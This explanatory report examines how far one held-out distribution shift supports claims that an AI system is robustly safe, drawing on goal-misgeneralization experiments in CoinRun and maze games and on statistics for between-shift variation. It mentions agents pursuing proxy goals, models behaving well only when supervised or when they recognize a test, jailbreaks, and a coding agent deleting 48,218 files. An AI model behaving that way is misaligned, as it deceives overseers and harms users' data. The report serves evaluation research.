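# How much evidence a single held-out shift gives about robust safe behavior

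## What a held-out shift is, and what is claimed from it

Developers train an AI system under one set of conditions and release it into others. Before release they usually test it, including under some conditions that were missing from training. For example, a language model that learned to behave well in chat may have to operate software tools, or a game-playing agent may meet a map with the goal in a new place. A change in conditions between training and testing is a *shift*. It is a *held-out shift* if the developers didn't use its test cases in training or in making development choices, such as which of several training runs to keep. When a system behaves well under one or a few held-out shifts, people often describe it as robustly safe. How well the tests support this description depends on what "robustly safe" means and on how the tested shifts relate to those the system will meet in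 *deployment*, which is real use, where its actions have real consequences.

### The ordinary held-out test

Most testing in machine learning starts from a simpler case, with no intended shift. Training data come from some source, and a *distribution* describes mathematically which cases that source yields and how often. Developers set part of the data aside, train the system on the rest, and then score it on the part they set aside.

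According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (Freiesleben and Zezulka, 2025), that score is a fair estimate of the system's average error on all further cases from the same source if the test cases are independent of the system (nobody trained on them), are independent random draws from a single distribution, and are numerous. Weaker versions of these conditions are sometimes enough. For example, if researchers have looked at the test results many times while improving their systems, the score may still be a fair estimate, but with a wider margin of error, so they need more test cases.

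The method works very well within those limits, but they are narrow. ImageNet is a large collection of labeled photographs on which image classifiers competed through the 2010s. In 2019 Recht and colleagues built a new test set by following the original collection procedure, and Freiesleben and Zezulka recount that well-known models did about 11 to 14% worse on it. Recht's team did not think years of tuning to the old test set explained the drop, because the gap was smaller for newer models, and tuning should have left it at least as large. They attributed the drop to subtle differences in how they had gathered the pictures, so they had introduced a shift while trying to avoid one. The models kept their ranking, but that is less useful for safety than their accuracy, because someone deciding whether to release a system wants to know how often it fails.

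### Testing out of distribution

A test is *in-distribution* when its cases come from the same source as the training data, and *out-of-distribution* when they come from a different one. Freiesleben and Zezulka use the term *extrapolation inference* for carrying a score over to a different source. This inference needs evidence that performance is stable across the related tasks and sources the claim is meant to cover, which a larger test set from the original source does not provide.

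The two-way label is also rather crude, because it doesn't show how far an input is from the training data or in what direction. *Broadening the training set for alignment*, an essay by a former neural network researcher, gives the example of a network that learns to recognize forks. A new fork of a familiar design, seen at a familiar angle, is technically out-of-distribution. So is a two-tined wooden fork seen from below through a glass table with a lamp behind it. The essay puts most current evaluations near the familiar fork, just past the edge of the training data. That placement is one researcher's impression and isn't based on a count, but the point about distance doesn't depend on it. As for direction, a network that has seen forks with three to five tines, in every material and light, may still fail to recognize a fork with six.

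A useful name for a shift therefore states what changed. Wibowo, Santos and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a scheme for agents that learn by trial and error from a numerical reward. On their account five things can change:

- the starting situation
- what the agent observes of the situation
- how the trained agent runs (at lower numerical precision, say)
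- how the world responds to the agent's actions
- how the reward follows from them

They also distinguish a shift from mere variation. If obstacles move one cell per step under a fixed rule, the agent sees something different at every step, but no shift has occurred. A shift occurs when random moves replace that rule.

Wibowo and colleagues compared learning methods across published benchmarks and their own small grid-world experiments, and found that the best method depended on what had changed. None of the studies they selected had tested a change in observation or in how the trained agent runs. They recommend claiming robustness only to changes that have been tested.

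### Safety failures as misgeneralization

Shift is an old problem in machine learning, and *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda by Plaut at UC Berkeley, argues that it is also a safety problem. A system presumably behaved acceptably in training, or its developers would not have released it. If it then does harm in use, the likely cause is some difference between training and use. Incorrect behavior under a shift is called *misgeneralization*.

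Some of the cases are ordinary. Neural networks trained to detect pneumonia on one hospital's X-rays did worse on X-rays from other hospitals than on held-out X-rays from the first. A self-driving car hit a pedestrian partly because it could not identify a person crossing the street away from a crosswalk. Plaut also counts jailbreaks, in which an adversary chooses the shift by crafting inputs to make a language model comply with harmful requests it was trained to refuse.

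Plaut uses the example of a coffee-making robot to explain why training can't remove the problem. The robot has been trained only on uncluttered surfaces, but in use it encounters a vase. Breaking the vase could be good, bad or neutral, and the training data fit all three equally well, so even a perfect learner couldn't tell from them which is right. Adding vases to the training data would fix this case, but the robot would still encounter other new situations, including some that did not exist when it was trained.

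Such cases often involve a *proxy*, a rule that gives the same behavior as the intended rule in some settings and different behavior in others. The standard example is the CoinRun agent, a video-game player that learned to run to the right-hand wall, where the coin always was in training. The worry is that an agent may be very good at following a proxy. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) used hypothetical cases to describe how a powerful AI system with a wrongly learned goal could pose a catastrophic risk.

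Plaut applies the same framing to alignment, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend. Nobody can observe an agent's "true" goal directly, and people ultimately care about behavior. On a behavioral definition, an agent that acts as intended in one situation is aligned in that situation, and the remaining question is whether it also does so in others. One critical shift on this view is from supervised to unsupervised operation, since an agent might behave well only while supervised. A related shift is from situations that a model recognizes as tests to those it does not. This recognition, called *evaluation awareness*, may change how the model behaves. The shift is hard to test because any test the model recognizes measures only how it behaves when it knows it is being tested.

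As Plaut says, the framing does not cover everything. Several agents that are each safe alone may do harm together. A failure may also have been present in training but too rare to notice. Rare failures matter for test design because if a failure occurs once in 100,000 episodes under all conditions, only running more episodes will help find it, not testing a greater variety of conditions.

### Episodes, levels, environments and shifts

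Test results usually come with a count, which may be of episodes, levels, environments or shifts, and these are easy to confuse. An *episode* is one run of the system from start to finish. A *level* is one instance that an environment's generator produces, such as one game map. An *environment* is one concrete setting in which testers run and score the system. A *shift* is the widest unit, and testers may represent it with one environment or many.

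The vocabulary comes from video games. In Procgen, a suite of games in which a program generates the maps, each game is a collection of levels, and a number called a seed determines which level the player gets. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) includes in its formal definition the requirement that the level stay the same throughout an episode and change only between episodes. The standard Procgen procedure trains an agent on 200 levels and tests it on the full range that the same generator can produce, so most of the test levels are new to the agent but come from the same source as the training levels.

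In an invented example, a developer trains a coding agent (a language model that writes code and runs commands) not to delete files without permission. The developer then tests the agent on one company's code base, which was not used in training or development. In 1,000 test episodes, the agent never deletes a file without permission.

| Unit | In the invented example | How many |
|---|---|---|
| Episode | one attempt at one programming task | 1,000 |
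| Level | one task, with the files in one starting state | at most 1,000; fewer if tasks repeat |
| Environment | a copy of the new company's code base, with the agent's tools and the scoring rule | 1 |
| Shift | from the code bases in the training to another company's | 1 |

The *failure rate* in an environment is the share of episodes in which the system acts unsafely, here 0%. A *safety evaluation* is a fixed set of test cases and a scoring rule meant to measure one kind of unsafe behavior. Here it consists of the tasks and the rule for counting violations. It takes at least two shifts to measure *between-shift variation*, which is how much the failure rate differs from one shift to another, apart from sampling noise (chance differences from running a limited number of episodes).

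The hazard is realistic. In September 2026, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* relayed a developer's account, from a now-deleted Reddit post, of Anthropic's agent Claude Code deleting 48,218 files from a live project. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* gives the cause in its title. A junction is a folder that points to another folder elsewhere on the disk, so a command that clears out the junction can delete the files in the other folder. If the invented company's code base contains no junctions, the agent could run there for a million episodes without encountering that hazard.

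### Three claims that "robustly safe" can mean

*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) recommends that evaluators start from the claim and ask what would support it, rather than start from the score and ask how good it is. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, is stricter about the form of the claim. On this view, evidence supports an inference from a particular result to specific unobserved cases under stated conditions, and the same result may support one such inference well and another hardly at all. Loose wording hides the difference. For example, Reynolds cites vendors who relied on how they had built their legal research tools to advertise them as "hallucination-free", meaning that the tools make nothing up. A later evaluation measured hallucination on more than 17% of queries.

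"Robustly safe" is loose in the same way. It can mean that the failure rate is low on average over a population of shifts, which this report calls the average claim. The evidence for it is a sample of shifts from that population, picked without regard to how the system does on them. The claim also needs a defined population. *Probable Domain Generalization via Quantile Risk Minimization* (Eastwood, Robey and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a distribution over candidate hospitals, which makes a medical system's error at the next hospital a random quantity with an average and a spread. For the coding agent, the population might be all the companies likely to buy it.

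An average failure rate can hide frequent failures at a few companies. If the agent never deletes a file improperly at 99 companies but does so in half of its episodes at the hundredth, its average failure rate is only 0.5%. Eastwood and colleagues object to averages on similar grounds. They propose a standard between the average and the worst case, which requires low error with a stated probability, for example at 95% of hospitals. This is more informative than an average, but it is still a claim about a population, so it still requires a sample of shifts.

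The phrase can also mean that the failure rate is low on every shift in a stated list, the listed-shifts claim. This claim involves no sampling of shifts. Instead, each shift on the list needs its own test with enough episodes, and a single untested shift leaves the claim unsettled. The claim also implies nothing about shifts that are not on the list, and writing "all possible shifts" does not solve this. Eastwood and colleagues point out that nobody can train for the worst case over all possible conditions, using data from only some of them, unless there are limits on how the conditions may differ. The same limitation applies to testing.

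Or it can mean that the system will cause no catastrophic failure in deployment. This no-catastrophe claim is about events rather than rates, so it depends on how much the system is used. At a failure rate of one in a million, ten million episodes would produce about ten failures. The harm from each failure depends on things outside the system. If the coding agent wipes a folder that has a backup, the company loses an afternoon of work, but if it wipes the only copy of the customer records, the company may not recover. Evidence about backups is therefore relevant to the no-catastrophe claim but not to the failure rate.

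The most extreme cases are what Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) calls severe harms, incidents "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". Direct testing isn't workable for these cases. As the essay *Giving AIs safe motivations* explains, the only direct way to check that an advanced AI would turn down a real chance to escape human control is to give it one, and a full loss of control allows no second try. The evidence has to come from staged situations instead, along with an argument for why behavior in them would carry over to the real one.

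Establishing one of these claims does not establish another. As in the example of the 100 companies, the average can be low even when the result at one company is terrible. A clean record on a list is weak evidence about the average if the list is unrepresentative, and a system with a mediocre failure rate may never cause a catastrophe if people keep it away from anything irreplaceable. The developer of the invented agent has one shift, one environment and 1,000 episodes without a violation. How strongly does that evidence support any of the three claims?

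## Thousands of new levels can amount to one shift

Adding cases is the obvious way to strengthen a test that has few, and a program can generate thousands. This method, called *procedural generation*, creates each Procgen level from a seed. Researchers can train an agent on some seeds and test it on others, so they know the agent has never seen the test levels. Experiments with generated games show the uses of this kind of test, and also limits that adding more levels can't overcome.

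### What more levels reveal

For years, researchers commonly trained and tested game-playing agents on the same levels, which made memorization hard to detect. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues, 2019) introduced the game CoinRun to measure it. Each level is an obstacle course seen from the side. The character starts at the far left, and the only reward is for reaching a single coin at the far right. Touching an obstacle ends the attempt. The level generator picks a difficulty from 1 to 3, which affects the number, length and height of the level's sections and how often obstacles appear.

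The team trained eight agents on sets of 100 to 16,000 levels, and a ninth on an effectively unlimited supply, of which it met about two million. All nine had the same amount of practice, and the team repeated the whole experiment five times with fresh training sets. It then scored the agents on levels from the same generator that none of them had seen. These are the average results for the better of the two network designs that it tried at every set size:

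| Training levels | Solved, of the training levels | Solved, of new levels |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.4% | 66.6% |
| 500 | 99.2% | 80.3% |
| 4,000 | 97.7% | 95.9% |
| 16,000 | 98.0% | 97.8% |
| Unlimited | 98.1% | 98.3% |

The gap between the last two columns measures *overfitting*, or reliance on details specific to the training levels. With 100 training levels, the agent was almost perfect on those levels but failed a third of the new ones. The number of levels needed to close the gap depends on the game. In a maze game from the same paper, agents trained on 16,000 mazes solved 99% of them but only 87% of new ones, and the gap closed only at around 128,000 training mazes.

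*Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020) extended the method to the 16 Procgen games, with training sets of 100 to 100,000 levels. Agents overfitted small training sets in almost every game and needed as many as 10,000 levels to close the gap between training and test performance.

In one experiment in the same paper, the agents always played the levels in a fixed order. An agent began each episode on level one, moved on when it finished a level, and went back to the start when it failed. It could in principle reach any number of levels, but it rarely got past the twentieth. In most games the agents became competent on the first several levels. When the team then shuffled the order, scores collapsed. The agents had learned "almost nothing" about levels in general, although their training scores had suggested steady progress.

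Testing on many new levels is useful because it rules out the explanation that an agent scored well by memorizing levels, which a test on a few familiar levels can't do. But the Procgen paper lists only the following as what CoinRun's generator varies, and the coin's position is not among them: the artwork and backgrounds, the number and type of platform sections, the location of crates, and the location and type of obstacles.

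### Moving the coin

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) used this omission in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained an agent on 100,000 CoinRun levels, each with the coin in its usual place against the wall at the right-hand end. The agent learned to reach the coin reliably. It passed by the standard of the earlier studies, since 100,000 levels is far more than CoinRun requires.

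The researchers then changed only the coin's position, putting it at a random reachable spot in each test level. The agent still dodged enemies and cleared obstacles, but it generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. It had kept its skills and used them to pursue a proxy goal, "go right", which had earned full reward on every training level.

An agent that ignores the coin will still run into it sometimes, because the coin often lies on the way. The team therefore measured how often an agent would hit an invisible coin. The team's agent missed the visible coin somewhat less often than this baseline implied, so it may have had a slight tendency to move toward the coin.

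Langosco and colleagues then placed the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels, and the agent went for the coin far more often in the test. Raising that share helped further. The 100,000 levels had varied in layout, but they write that "diversity of a different sort is needed".

Moving the coin showed that the agent was not simply pursuing coins, but it did not show whether the agent was heading right or heading for the end wall. To find out which, the team made the wall passable. The agent carried on through the wall in all 114 episodes in which it reached it. This second change to the game was necessary because no number of levels with moved coins and solid walls could have distinguished the two goals.

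*Goal Misgeneralization* also reports a replication that used a different training algorithm and about 100 million training levels, a thousand times as many as the original. Agents trained with the coin at the end of the level again ran past it when it was elsewhere. They earned nearly the same reward when the coin was invisible, so they collected coins only by accident. The researchers averaged the results over ten training runs and 1,000 episodes, so the finding doesn't depend on one unusual agent. They also trained other agents with the coin placed anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level, and those agents learned to find coins anywhere in the level.

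A later paper shows how a large test can mislead if one reads only the score. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained a standard agent on 100,000 ordinary *CoinRun* levels and tested it on 50,000 levels with moved coins. The agent got the coin in 59.13% of the test levels, while a crude program that only moves right, with random jumps and drops, got it in 55.50%. The team thought the 3.63-point difference could come entirely from the agent's skill at avoiding monsters and pits. With so many levels, chance error in the agent's score is under half a percentage point, but without the comparison that score could be mistaken for partial success at learning the goal. In one recorded level, the agent jumps against the right-hand wall indefinitely, with the coin in view behind it.

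The paper's main purpose was to promote a proprietary method from Aligned AI, the company of two of its authors. An agent trained with that method got the coin in 71.70% of levels, after a person had chosen between two candidate goals for it. This agent had first explored 50 levels with moved coins and then trained further on such levels, though without being told when it earned a reward. Coin position was therefore a held-out shift only for the standard agent, and the 71.70% is weaker evidence of how the company's method would handle a change that the agent had not seen in training.

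### Mazes, keys and chests

Langosco and colleagues also tested properties other than coin position. In a maze game, they trained a mouse with the cheese always in the upper right corner. When the cheese was moved, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner. They also trained mice with the cheese placed at random within a region around that corner, using a larger region in each experiment. The mice kept relying on location until the region was quite large. This is less encouraging than the CoinRun result, where a little variation helped a lot.

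In another maze, an agent was trained to reach a yellow diagonal line in a random place. In the test, it had to choose between a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. Training had not determined whether the color or the shape mattered, because neither had ever changed. The agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, excluding those where it had to cross the line to reach the gem.

In the last game, opening a chest used up a key, and only opening chests earned reward. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, and the agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though it could use only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the key icons in the inventory display in the corner of the screen.

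The color result later turned out to be narrower than it looked. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, rebuilt the maze in a simpler form, trained over 1,000 agents and ran them for more than ten million episodes. They noticed that shrinking the original picture to the agent's resolution had made lines invisible about half the time, and gems only about a fifth of the time. With this flaw removed, most agents still chose the yellow gem over a red line, but many chose the line when it was green.

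Their explanation is that the agents receive each picture as separate red, green and blue channels, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. An agent can learn to find a yellow line through either channel, and which one it uses is arbitrary. The evidence for this is fairly good but incomplete. In a version with plain black backgrounds, an agent's choice between red and green lines accounted for just over half the variation in how strongly it favored the yellow gem over the red line.

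A test with a red line and a yellow gem therefore supports a claim about red lines and yellow gems. It doesn't establish the much broader claim that the agent prefers color to shape, which failed when one color was changed. The result may not carry over to another agent with the same training. Ramanauskas and Şimşek changed only the random seed between training runs and got equally capable agents with opposite preferences. In a further batch of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one combined high skill with a strong preference for a white gem over a yellow line, and testing a few of the others would not have led anyone to expect it.

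### Counting levels and counting shifts

An agent that goes to the coin and an agent that goes to the right-hand wall behave the same way on every level where the coin is at the wall. The expected difference between their scores is zero whether they are tested on one level or 100 million. A perfect score on such levels therefore doesn't change the relative odds that an agent learned to go to the coin rather than the wall.

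Testing on more levels from the same generator gives a tighter estimate of the failure rate over that generator's range. It can also expose memorization or dependence on any property that varies between levels, but not dependence on a property the generator holds fixed. The fixed property may be an object's place or color, or a relation between two things, such as the ratio of keys to chests.

A test report should therefore give both the number of levels and the number of shifts. The 50,000 levels with moved coins test one shift, in coin position. The 10,000 episodes on which the CoinRun team scored each agent test no shift, because the new levels came from the same source as the training levels. Likewise, 10,000 generated code bases would not test how the earlier coding agent handles junctions if no code base contained a junction.

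### Whether a rich generator contains many shifts

One objection could be that this applies only to a poor generator. A good generator varies dozens of properties, so a test built with it would seem to contain dozens of shifts.

This objection is partly right, because a generator can supply many shifts if the developers leave part of its range out of training. The replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* did this by training with coins in the rightmost 20% of the level and testing with coins everywhere. If training already covers the full range, though, the test levels are in-distribution, however much they vary. The CoinRun results also support the objection. Once coin position varied at all in training, the agents coped with positions well outside what they had mostly seen.

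But CoinRun's generator was already rich by the objection's standard. It varied layouts, obstacles, crates and scenery, but not the one property that mattered. Mandi, Abbeel and James (2022), in *On the Effectiveness of Fine-tuning Versus Meta-reinforcement Learning*, similarly distinguish variations of one task from different tasks. They used CoinRun, which is part of the Procgen benchmark, with up to 10,000 training levels, along with a set of robot tasks and a set of Atari games. They ranked Procgen the easiest of the three because only colors and layouts vary. They were studying how quickly agents adapt to new tasks, and the ranking is a judgment made in advance, but it suggests how little variation 10,000 levels can cover. Some robot benchmarks address this problem by changing one named property at a time.

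Even when a generator varies the right property, it may do so too rarely. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines a level as *non-distinguishing* if every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the intended goal. A level is *distinguishing* if some best way of pursuing the proxy falls short on the intended goal by more than a chosen amount. A maze with the cheese in the usual corner is non-distinguishing, and most mazes with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

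Suppose a share α of the training levels is distinguishing, and the reward an agent can collect on a level runs from 0 to 1. An agent that pursues the proxy everywhere can lose reward only on the distinguishing levels, so its average loss is at most α. In practice, training stops when the agent's average reward is within some margin ε of the best possible. If α is no larger than ε, an agent that pursues the proxy can count as fully trained. The theorem shows that this outcome is possible, but not how likely it is.

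The team built three maze games and varied the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With standard training, agents in two of the games kept following the proxy until the share reached about 10%. In the third game, 1% was enough. The 2% threshold that worked in CoinRun therefore doesn't hold for every game, and a developer can't assume that a small share of unusual levels will be enough.

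The same arithmetic applies to testing. If 1% of test levels are distinguishing, an agent that follows the proxy can still average 99%, so someone who sees only the average may not notice a problem. A safety evaluation that examines every violation is more likely to find it. If the agent fails on every distinguishing level, a random sample of 1,000 levels would almost certainly include a failure. But if only one level in 100,000 is distinguishing, a sample of 1,000 would include no distinguishing levels about 99% of the time.

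Training on levels where the agent does badly is a partial remedy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared standard training with methods that look for and train on the levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible result. In the game with the cheese in the corner, all of these methods produced agents that went for the cheese when 1% of levels were distinguishing. The strongest version worked in all three games at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels they tried, down to one in 100,000. But it could calculate the best possible result for each maze exactly, which isn't possible in real tasks. A version that had to estimate this result did worse than standard training in the game with keys and chests.

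The strongest method searches by making small edits to existing levels. In the main experiments, these edits could not turn a non-distinguishing level into a distinguishing one, so the search could not find any if the generator supplied none. When the edits were allowed to create distinguishing levels, the method prevented the failure even if the generator supplied none. Search can therefore make up for distinguishing levels being rare, but only if the generator or the edits can produce them. These were training experiments, but evaluators who searched for test levels in the same way would face the same limit.

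That is hard to do for systems used in the real world, because some conditions that stay fixed during training are ones few people would think to vary. *Goal Misgeneralization* describes a hypothetical scheduling assistant that learned before the COVID-19 pandemic that its user likes to meet friends in restaurants, and that keeps booking tables once the pandemic has begun. Throughout its training there was no pandemic, just as there was no major world war and rich countries had plenty of clean water.

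Researchers designed most of these experiments to produce a failure, so they show that a fixed property can hide one but give little evidence of how often this happens. *Goal Misgeneralization* makes this point about its own examples and proposes measuring what fraction of the properties fixed in training cause failures when varied. A small fraction would make a test on a few shifts more reassuring than the coin experiment suggests.

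### When one result predicts another

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) gives some grounds for hope. Brown and Young trained 298 agents in generated mazes. Each agent learned to reach an object of a particular color and shape, such as a red cross, and most then had a second stage of training with a different object. The tests used 276 environments, one for each possible pair of 24 objects. Each agent played 100 episodes in each environment, and Brown and Young recorded which object it reached first.

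They then checked whether results on some object pairs predicted results on others for the 108 agents trained without a distracting second object in the maze. For each agent, they gave every object a score and modeled the probability of choosing object A over object B as σ(score of A − score of B), where σ is a curve that turns any number into a probability. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the pairs. On the remaining quarter, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of cases, compared with about 50% for guessing, even though nothing in the training required the agents to be this consistent.

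So a result under one change can carry over to others, at least when the changes are closely related. All 276 environments vary the same two properties, the color and shape of the objects, and the prediction used about 200 pairs per agent. Brown and Young also used one type of network and one kind of game. They did a single training run for each sequence of goals, so they could not see the differences between seeds that Ramanauskas and Şimşek found.

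They also found that shape generally guided their agents more than color, the reverse of the 2022 maze result. This is another reason not to infer a general preference from one pair of objects.

Their other main finding is that preferences from the first stage of training persisted after the second, even for colors and shapes that played no part in the second goal. Developers also train large language models in stages, so an evaluator who varies only the conditions of the last stage could miss a preference left over from an earlier one.

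## What the number of tested shifts allows one to infer

The hypothetical coding agent ran 1,000 episodes on one new company's code base and never deleted a file without permission. Its developer wants to know how far this result applies to other companies. That depends on how much the agent's failure rate differs between companies, and episodes at a single company contain no information about that. A standard statistical model shows why, and also gives the number of shifts an evaluator would need for a given conclusion, as long as the shifts are a random sample.

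### Two sources of error

The shifts an agent might face can be treated as a population. For the coding agent, these could be the changes from the training code bases to those of each company that might buy it. The agent has a true failure rate on each shift, and these rates have mean μ and standard deviation τ, which measures the between-shift variation. An evaluator draws k shifts at random, runs n episodes on each, and averages the k observed failure rates to estimate μ.

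Each observed rate misses μ for two reasons. The true rate on that shift differs from μ, which adds a variance of τ². The observed rate also differs from the true rate by chance, because n is limited. This adds σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of a single episode's outcome within a shift, averaged over the shifts. The two errors are uncorrelated, so their variances add, and averaging over k independently drawn shifts divides the total by k:

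variance of the estimated mean = τ²/k + σ²/(kn)

Running more episodes per shift shrinks only the second term. Suppose the average failure rate is 2% and the between-shift spread, τ, is 5 percentage points. This could happen if the agent fails in 14.5% of episodes at about one company in seven and never fails at the others. With 1,000 episodes at one company, the within-shift error is about 0.4 points, but τ stays at 5 points however many episodes the developer runs. The developer also has about a six in seven chance of picking a company where the agent never fails and seeing a perfect score.

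Spreading the same 1,000 episodes over ten companies would cut the total error from about 5 points to 1.6. Running one episode at each of 1,000 companies would cut it to 0.4. Spreading the episodes as widely as possible therefore gives the best estimate of an average. But setting up a new environment usually takes much more work than running another episode, and one episode per company can't show which companies have the problem.

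With k = 1, the evaluator can't estimate the first term. The usual estimate of τ² is based on how much the observed rates differ from each other, so it needs at least two rates. (The formula divides by k − 1, which is zero here.) A perfect score on one shift would be expected if all companies were alike, but it is also the most likely result in the example with one bad company in seven.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives the same formula for language model tests, with questions in place of shifts and repeated answers in place of episodes. In one worked example, the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions. Asking each question twice instead of once cuts the variance by a third, and asking six times cuts it by five ninths. Repetition can't cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from which questions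 were in the test.

### Treating a sample as the whole population

In 1973 the psycholinguist Herbert Clark named this mistake the "language-as-fixed-effect fallacy", and psychologists have argued about it since. Suppose researchers measure how fast people read twenty nouns and twenty verbs, and want to conclude something about nouns and verbs in general. If they treat the readers as a random sample but the words as fixed, their calculation is correct only for those forty words. With enough readers, a few odd words can produce a statistically significant difference between nouns and verbs that doesn't exist in the language.

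Forster and Dickinson's simulations in *More on the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy* showed that, in extreme cases, the tests then in use produced false positives at least ten times as often as they should have. The corrected tests were very conservative when the words hardly differed, so they could miss real effects.

The psychologist Tal Yarkoni argues in *The generalizability crisis* that the habit persists in his field. Researchers routinely model the differences between people, but few do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, although they clearly intend to generalize over these too. They end up making "sweeping verbal generalizations" that have little connection to their statistics. A developer who calls the coding agent robustly safe after testing it on one code base does the same thing. The developer analyzes the episodes as a sample and the code base as fixed, but makes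 a claim about code bases in general. If the claim is about a training method rather than one trained agent, the training runs are a sample as well. Ramanauskas and Şimşek got opposite preferences in their maze agents by changing only the random seed.

Language model evaluations have a similar problem when test questions come in groups. Miller recommends *clustered standard errors*, which account for similarity among results within a group. If the results in a group are perfectly correlated, the group counts as one observation, and if they are unrelated, each result counts separately. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about 588 passages. On results from Anthropic's models, Miller found a clustered standard error 3.05 times the ordinary one, about what 1,000 independent questions would give. The ratio was 1.88 for MGSM, which consists of 250 math questions in ten languages, but only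 1.10 for RACE-H, another reading test, so the size of the correction has to be estimated from the data.

Clustering standard errors by shift would be a natural remedy for safety tests, but it fails when there is only one shift. The differences between the episode scores and their average always add up to zero, so with a single cluster the formula gives an error of practically zero. An evaluator who enters the results of one shift into the software could therefore get a very small error bar when the uncertainty is greatest. Many evaluators don't calculate error bars. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for such calculations, describes a literature in which researchers still largely treat a score as an exact measurement.

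### What a clean record rules out

Safety tests often end with no failures, and the usual standard error formula is unreliable in that case. For an observed failure rate r in n episodes, it gives √(r(1 − r)/n), which is zero when r is zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against such error bars, which rely on a large-sample approximation, for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. Few tests will have that many if each data point is a shift.

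For a clean record, an exact bound is easy to derive. If the true failure rate on the tested shift is p, the chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5% when

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

so any higher failure rate would have produced a clean record less than 5% of the time. For 1,000 episodes the bound is 0.3%. A handy approximation is 3/n, known as the *rule of three*.

The same reasoning works for shifts. Call a shift bad if the agent's failure rate on it is above 1%, and let q be the share of bad shifts in the population. A random sample of k shifts contains no bad ones with probability (1 − q)ᵏ, so if none of the sampled shifts is bad, the 95% upper bound on q is 1 − 0.05^(1/k). For k = 1, the bound is 95%. So although the developer can say with 95% confidence that the agent fails in at most 0.3% of episodes on the tested code base, its failure rate could still be above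 1% at up to 95% of companies.

| Shifts tested, none of them bad | Share of shifts that could still be bad (95% bound) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

If one shift in the sample is bad, the evaluator needs 93 shifts instead of 59 to keep the bound at 5%.

The table assumes that testing always detects a bad shift. With 1,000 episodes per shift, this is nearly true, since a failure rate of 1% would go unnoticed only about once in 23,000 tests. With 100 episodes, it would go unnoticed 37% of the time, and the bound for 59 clean shifts would rise from 5% to about 8%.

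If the record contains no failures, the bounds in the table also apply to the average failure rate. Among agents with an average failure rate of q, the one most likely to pass without a failure is one that fails in every episode on a share q of shifts and never on the rest. It passes k randomly drawn shifts with probability (1 − q)ᵏ, however many episodes the evaluator runs on each. Ten shifts of 1,000 episodes each without a failure therefore bound the average failure rate at 26%, not at the 0.03% obtained by pooling the 10,000 episodes and applying the rule of three.

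The 26% figure allows for the worst case, and most agents' failures are probably less concentrated than that. An evaluator who knew that failures were spread evenly over shifts could use the much lower figure, but knowing this about τ requires testing several shifts or understanding the system.

### Predicting the next shift

A buyer may care less about the share of bad shifts than about whether the next one will be bad. A probability for that requires some opinion from before the test, called a *prior*. Laplace's rule of succession, from the eighteenth century, starts by treating every possible share of bad shifts, from 0 to 100%, as equally likely. After k good shifts and no bad ones, the weight on each share q is proportional to (1 − q)ᵏ, and averaging 1 − q with these weights gives

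probability that the next shift is good = (k + 1)/(k + 2)

This is 67% after one shift, 86% after five and 92% after ten.

The prior matters a lot when k is small. Someone who expects 90% of shifts to be good, with as much confidence as if they had seen nine good shifts and one bad one, moves only to 91% after a single pass. Someone who is sure that the agent is either good everywhere or bad everywhere, and thinks the two equally likely, moves from 50% to 100% confidence that it is good everywhere. The second person learns so much because their prior rules out any variation between shifts. Much of the disagreement about what one held-out shift shows is probably due to whether people make this assumption.

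The evidence so far is mixed on whether behavior under one shift predicts behavior under another. Brown and Young could predict their agents' choices between some objects from their choices between others, but in Ramanauskas and Şimşek's maze, changing a line from red to green reversed many agents' choices. For language models, the closest evidence is how well results on one safety evaluation predict results on another.

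If the tested shifts have different failure rates, the spread between them can be used for prediction. Let m be the average of the k observed rates and s their standard deviation. If the rates follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, a 95% prediction interval for the rate on the next shift is

m ± t × s × √(1 + 1/k)

The 1 under the square root accounts for the next shift's own distance from the average, and the 1/k accounts for the error in m. The factor t comes from Student's t-distribution and is large for small k because s is then unreliable. The interval is about ±15.6 standard deviations for k = 2, ±3.0 for k = 5 and ±2.4 for k = 10. It never falls below ±1.96, however many shifts the evaluator tests.

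For example, if the agent fails in 1% of episodes at one company and 3% at another, then m is 2%, s is 1.4 points, and the interval extends 22 points either way, so the next company's rate could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 24%. With five companies and the same m and s, the upper end would be about 6%. These figures are rough, since failure rates can't go below zero and often include a few high values that don't fit a normal distribution. If all the observed rates are zero, s is zero and the method is useless, so the zero-failure bound is better.

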